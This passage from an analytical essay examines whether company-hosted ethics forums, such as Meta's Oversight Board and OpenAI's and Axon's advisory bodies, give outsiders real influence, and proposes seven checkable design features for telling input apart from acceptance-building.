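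Several of these terms resemble the commission's recommendations, but the attorneys general began reviewing the plan before the commission existed and could have asked for these terms without its report. Some critics considered the nonprofit's control nominal. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer a reporter's request for details on how it would keep the nonprofit independent. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Musk's lawsuit against the company.

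So the commission neither replaced public oversight nor visibly delayed it. It might have helped OpenAI get milder terms, though nothing on the public record shows this. The case was also fairly easy for public authority, because charity law already existed and two officials had the power and staff to use it. The model of pre-emption applies most directly where there is no law yet and citizens would have to pay for a long campaign to get one. A company in that situation can gain much more from looking responsible than OpenAI could, because an official was going to examine OpenAI's plans anyway.

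### Advisers and companies that support laws

Before the commission favoured public rules, Axon's advisory board had supported laws on licence plate readers. Both groups used positions that a company had given them to argue for limits on that company's freedom, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forums always weaken the case for law. Legislators could use this advice only because the groups published it.

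At least one AI company has both hosted conversations about ethics and supported binding rules. Anthropic has consulted religious thinkers about Claude's character, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

A company that wanted no rules would have had little reason to endorse the bill, but one that expected a law anyway might want to influence it. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture". Large companies can usually afford to comply with new rules more easily than small competitors. A company might also want a law for a less cynical reason: if it takes expensive precautions alone, it may lose customers and staff to rivals, whereas a law would bind all of them.

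Anthropic's endorsement is therefore better evidence about the company than about its forums. Legislators will learn more from a bill that includes something its corporate supporters did not ask for and would find expensive, such as liability for harm their models do to third parties. If a company then opposes the bill and argues that its ethics board or public consultations make the measure unnecessary, it will be using the forum as critics fear.

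## Design features that separate input from acceptance-building

Legislators often have to judge a company's consultation with outsiders before its results are visible. One view is that the forum's written terms are the best guide, because good terms oblige even a reluctant company to deal with objections, while a sincere company can waste the advice it receives if the terms are bad. The bioethicist Glenn McGee took this approach in 2001 when he listed his conditions for corporate ethics boards.

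In *Public Participation Methods*, Rowe and Frewer (2000) listed nine more general criteria, mainly for bodies that consult the public about science and technology policy. Five affect whether the wider public will accept the process. Participants should be representative, organisers should be independent, involvement should start early, the result should influence policy, and the public should be able to see how. The other four affect how well the process works. Participants need adequate resources, a clear task and a structured way of reaching decisions, and the process should have a reasonable cost. Rowe and Frewer wanted both kinds because fairness does not guarantee a good decision, and people may reject even a good one if the process looks unfair.

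Rowe and Frewer also rated eight methods of consultation. Advisory committees whose members the sponsor selects rated lower on independence than citizens' juries, whose members a panel of stakeholders selects. They stressed that these ratings were only their own opinions.

Seven features of company-hosted forums seem most useful for telling whether the company wants input or acceptance, and outsiders can check them without guessing at anyone's motives.

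| Feature | What goes wrong without it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The question includes "do not build" | Objectors can only suggest improvements | Whether the written remit lets participants recommend cancellation |
| The host does not choose all the members | The company invites people who already agree | Who nominated each member, and who can remove one |
| Secure money and tenure | Members soften their advice to keep their places | How many years of funding the company has already handed over |
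| Access to plans before commitment | Members see only finished products | The date of the first briefing, and the date of the first big contract or public promise |
| Freedom to publish dissent | Unwelcome advice stays private | The confidentiality terms, and whether any minority view has appeared |
| A written reply with reasons by a deadline | The company can ignore advice without saying so | Whether every recommendation has a dated answer |
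| Later checks on promises | The company agrees and then does nothing | A public record of what it did, kept by somebody else |

### The question and the members

Organisers can easily write a remit that lets participants recommend cancellation, so it is worth checking whether they give participants a chance to do so. A survey, for instance, could include the answer "the company should not sell this", and the organisers could publish how many people chose it. If only 6 percent of a well-informed sample did, the company would have better evidence of public support than if it had never asked.

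Rowe and Frewer describe consultations in which people can choose among sites for a hazardous facility but can't discuss whether it is needed. They treat this as a problem of involving people too late. But critics in the Berlin assessment of GM crops asked for a broader question at the first conference and didn't get it, so starting early is not enough.

A company can give up some or all of its control over the membership. It might appoint a few people and let them choose the rest, or ask outside organisations to nominate candidates. The first appointments matter most if those members choose their successors. In a public consultation, random selection similarly reduces the company's control over who takes part.

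Rowe and Frewer suggest that a sponsor's willingness to accept independent participants and organisers may distinguish a real attempt to get input from an attempt to legitimise a decision it has already made. They add that the sponsor can safely accept this independence because it keeps control over how it will use the conclusions. That control should reassure companies, but it also means that an independent forum may have no effect.

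It is less obvious whether a board should include people who reject the product outright. Rowe and Frewer warn that giving every viewpoint a place in a small group can dilute the majority's influence. That is a problem if the group is meant to represent the public. But an advisory board's job is to find the serious objections, so one or two seats for opponents seem reasonable even if few people share their view.

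### Money, tenure and access

An adviser whose contract comes up for renewal every year has a reason to agree with the company. Fixed terms reduce that pressure, as does a rule that the company can remove members for misconduct but never for their opinions. The company can also fund the board several years in advance through a separate trust, so that it can't punish an unwelcome report by cutting the next budget.

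Advisers with more access to a company's information tend to risk more by criticizing it. Employees on an internal committee like Eli Lilly's can often see confidential plans, but the company can dismiss them. Outside advisers risk less by speaking up, but they depend on what the company shows them, and even honest managers may leave out what they would rather not discuss. Outside advisers therefore need the right to question staff directly and a budget for their own investigations, like the one DeepMind's health reviewers used for a security audit.

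Giving members more documents does not always help. The environmental groups that walked out in Berlin complained that they received too many, too late. Rowe and Frewer recommend short summaries without jargon, but a host that writes the only summary largely determines what members notice.

The simplest way to tell whether advisers had early access is to compare the date they were briefed with the date the company announced its plan. OpenAI, for example, briefed its well-being council on erotic chats three months after announcing them. A company can still change its mind at that stage, but its advisers have to ask it to reverse a plan it has already made public.

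### Dissent, replies and later checks

Companies have legitimate secrets, so a forum usually needs some confidentiality. One workable rule would let members publish any opinion after giving the company two weeks to point out trade secrets. Rowe and Frewer advise organisers who withhold information to say what kind it is and why they are withholding it.

Rules for voting and calling meetings can also suppress dissent. If a board needs a two-thirds majority to issue advice, or can meet only when the company calls a meeting, it may have nothing on record when a controversial product appears. The rules can prevent this by having the board publish majority and minority views together and by letting any three members call a meeting.

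According to the business school IMD, leaders at the drug company Merck must explain in writing any decision not to follow the advice of the company's digital ethics panel. This rule would be more useful to outsiders if Merck had to publish the explanation by a deadline. Written reasons also show whether the remaining disagreement is over facts, such as how well an age check works, or over values.

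Rowe and Frewer also suggest that sponsors publicise any advice they adopted despite their own resistance. Rowe and Frewer were concerned with the sponsor's credibility, but such cases are also much better evidence of influence than suggestions the company liked from the start.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the strongest structure any technology company has tried. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018, when public trust in the company was very low. The board selected its first cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to it over a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals. Its 21 members come from around the world.

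Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which finances a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and later committed another $150 million. According to the Oversight Board, Meta cannot take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board and its work. Meta appointed the trustees, but a committee of board members proposes new members, who serve three-year terms.

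The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. Its recommendations on general policy are not binding, but Meta must reply to them publicly within 60 days. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta has kept its promises to follow the rulings and answer the recommendations. A case about one post can also lead to a wider change. The board argued that Iranian protesters who wrote "marg bar Khamenei" meant "down with Khamenei" and were not threatening to kill him. Meta then allowed the slogan, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 percent across the same set of pages, groups and accounts.

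It is harder to say how often Meta follows the recommendations. According to the board's review, Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300. The Oversight Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), lists 60 percent of more than 250 as "implemented or in progress", which may be an older count. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80 percent of 326, but this includes recommendations Meta has only agreed to explore.

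Readers can check these totals against the Oversight Board's public tracker, which covers each recommendation. *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains the tracker's seven categories, which separate changes confirmed by published information from changes that Meta merely reports. Another category covers recommendations that Meta "omitted, declined or reframed". This is a sensible precaution, because in some early cases Meta answered a slightly different recommendation from the one the board had made. None of the other forums discussed so far keeps a comparable record.

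The board's work on "cross-check" shows both what it can do and how much it depends on Meta for information. The programme gave posts by high-profile users extra reviews before Meta removed them, so harmful posts could stay up for weeks. The board made 32 recommendations. Meta adopted 26 at least partly, but refused to reveal which politicians and businesses benefited, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. Meta later reported a 96 percent fall in the time it took to resolve most of these reviews. However, the board investigated cross-check after a whistleblower had made it public, and members can't use a right to ask questions about a programme they don't know exists.

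The board's remit is also narrow. A user can ask it whether Meta should have removed a post, but nobody can ask it to stop a new product. The board wants to advise on products while Meta is developing them, but its review says it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". So even this unusually strong forum lacks the first feature in the table.

### The board in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its American fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. In April its Oversight Board criticised the company for acting "hastily" and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The advice came too late to shape the original decision.

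Later that year Meta did consult the board in advance, about taking Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, to other countries. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes that the board's opinion would cover which factors the company should consider in the international roll-out and how to weigh them. This assumed that there would be a roll-out. In September 2026, when Meta was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checking, the board urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Fixed terms and the right to publish make it easier for members to go beyond the question a company gives them, as they did here.

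By then the board's funding was less secure. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. In May, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, by the board's co-chair Paolo Carozza, announced extra money to keep the board running through 2028 but did not say how much. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put the amount at $13 million. In 2024, Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

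The members' criticism did not noticeably soften. About a week after the announcement, the board said that Meta's process for banning accounts raised "serious questions" (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In September it called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, 2026). This is good evidence that secure terms protect candour. But Meta can reduce the board's influence without silencing anyone, because a board with fewer staff and referrals will examine less.

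Some critics think the board was never powerful enough. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights argues that moderation on Meta's platforms has got worse since the board began and that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster", according to eNCA's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work*. Moderation might have got even worse without the board, but Penfrat is right that 21 part-time members can review only a tiny share of what billions of people post.

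### The same objection in two forums

To see how much the terms matter, suppose a company plans to sell a companion chatbot that phones older people who live alone and chats with them every morning. A home carer thinks nobody should sell it. She expects relatives to visit less once they know the chatbot is calling, and local councils to use it as an excuse to cut paid visits.

If the company wants acceptance, it might convene a panel ten weeks before the launch. Its communications team invites eight people, including a doctor who studies ageing and the director of a charity that will receive free subscriptions, and asks them how to make older people comfortable with the chatbot. The team includes the carer because the company wants somebody with practical experience. She makes her objection on the first afternoon. The facilitator's headings are privacy, ease of use and well-being, so he records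 her objection as "importance of human contact" under well-being. The engineers take this seriously and add a weekly reminder to phone a friend. The company then announces that carers helped to shape the product.

The company is now using the carer's contribution to promote a chatbot she argued against selling, although nobody in this story has lied and the reminder may do some good.

If the company wanted input, it would start the forum 18 months before the planned launch, before signing any contracts with councils, and pay for three years of the forum's work in advance. A carers' union, an older people's charity and a university would each nominate four of the twelve members, and the union would nominate the same carer. The company would ask the members whether it should sell the chatbot at all and, if so, to whom. It would also show them its sales plan, which would confirm the carer's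 suspicion that the company expects councils to be its biggest customers.

Part of her objection is factual, so the members commission a trial. Suppose it finds that relatives visit people who have the chatbot four times a month instead of five, but that these people feel less lonely. The members still disagree. Some think older people are entitled to accept fewer visits in exchange for daily company, while the carer thinks it is wrong to offer them that bargain. Five members vote against any sale, and seven vote to allow sales to individuals but not to councils. The forum publishes both positions and the reasons for them, and the company has 60 days to reply.

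The company replies that it will sell to individuals, because most people in the trial wanted to keep the chatbot. It will also sell to councils, against the advice of all twelve members, but only under contracts that forbid cutting visits. A year after the launch, the members check and find that two of the nine councils have cut visits. They publish the names, and the company has to decide in public whether to enforce its contracts.

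The carer fails to stop the chatbot in either forum. But in the one designed for input, she learns who overruled her and why, and the company accepts a restriction that will probably reduce its sales. People in the two councils also get information they can take to their councillors. This process takes much longer and costs more, so a company would need a reason to choose it.

### What good terms cannot do

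The company could still shut down the better forum, as happened at Google and DeepMind. A trust protects the money already in it, but Meta can decline to add more. A contract also offers limited protection, because a company that breaks one may only have to pay compensation. Rights attached to shares are generally easier to enforce, which is an advantage of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. For an ordinary advisory board, the most realistic safeguard is probably to make closure slow and visible by requiring a year's notice and giving the board the right to publish a final report.

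Demanding terms may also put companies off holding a forum at all. The Oversight Board's founders hoped that other platforms would set up something similar, but none has, according to the board's review. Rowe and Frewer themselves advise sponsors to be wary of binding votes, which could force them to carry out a decision based on emotion or prejudice. IMD suggests that a company could train its own staff to make ethical choices instead of having an ethics board. That would at least avoid giving outsiders false reassurance, but the staff would still be judging their employer's products.

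Some of these features take much more effort than others. A company can publish a remit in a few hours, and a written answer to a recommendation takes not much longer, so it can hardly cite the effort as a reason to refuse either. It would be reasonable to expect both from every host, and to ask for a trust or binding powers only when a product could do serious harm.

A more difficult objection is that design may matter less than outside pressure. The advisers at OpenAI and Axon had no binding powers, yet both companies held products back when investors or the public were also objecting. Meta's board had much better terms, but they did not prevent the changes of January 2025. Rooprai (2026) says in *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* that these changes were widely seen as an attempt to ease conservative criticism and align with the incoming Trump administration. Rowe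 and Frewer make a similar point about consensus conferences, where ordinary people question experts and report their conclusions. These conferences clearly affected policy in Denmark, where the organisers had links to parliament, but conferences in Britain have no such links.

There is also little direct evidence that good design works. Rowe et al. (2008), who evaluated the 2003 British public debate GM Nation? against a set of criteria, noted how little evidence supports the claimed benefits of public engagement. Comparing companies would not easily fill this gap. Even if forums with strict terms changed more products, this may be because the companies that accept such terms were already willing to listen.

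Still, design affects how well outside pressure works, because people can press a company only about what they know. Axon's advisers knew the Taser drone well enough to explain in detail what was wrong with it when they resigned. At a company that nobody outside is watching, a well-designed forum would have much less leverage and would probably depend, as SmithKline Beecham's board did, on an executive who wanted to hear from it.
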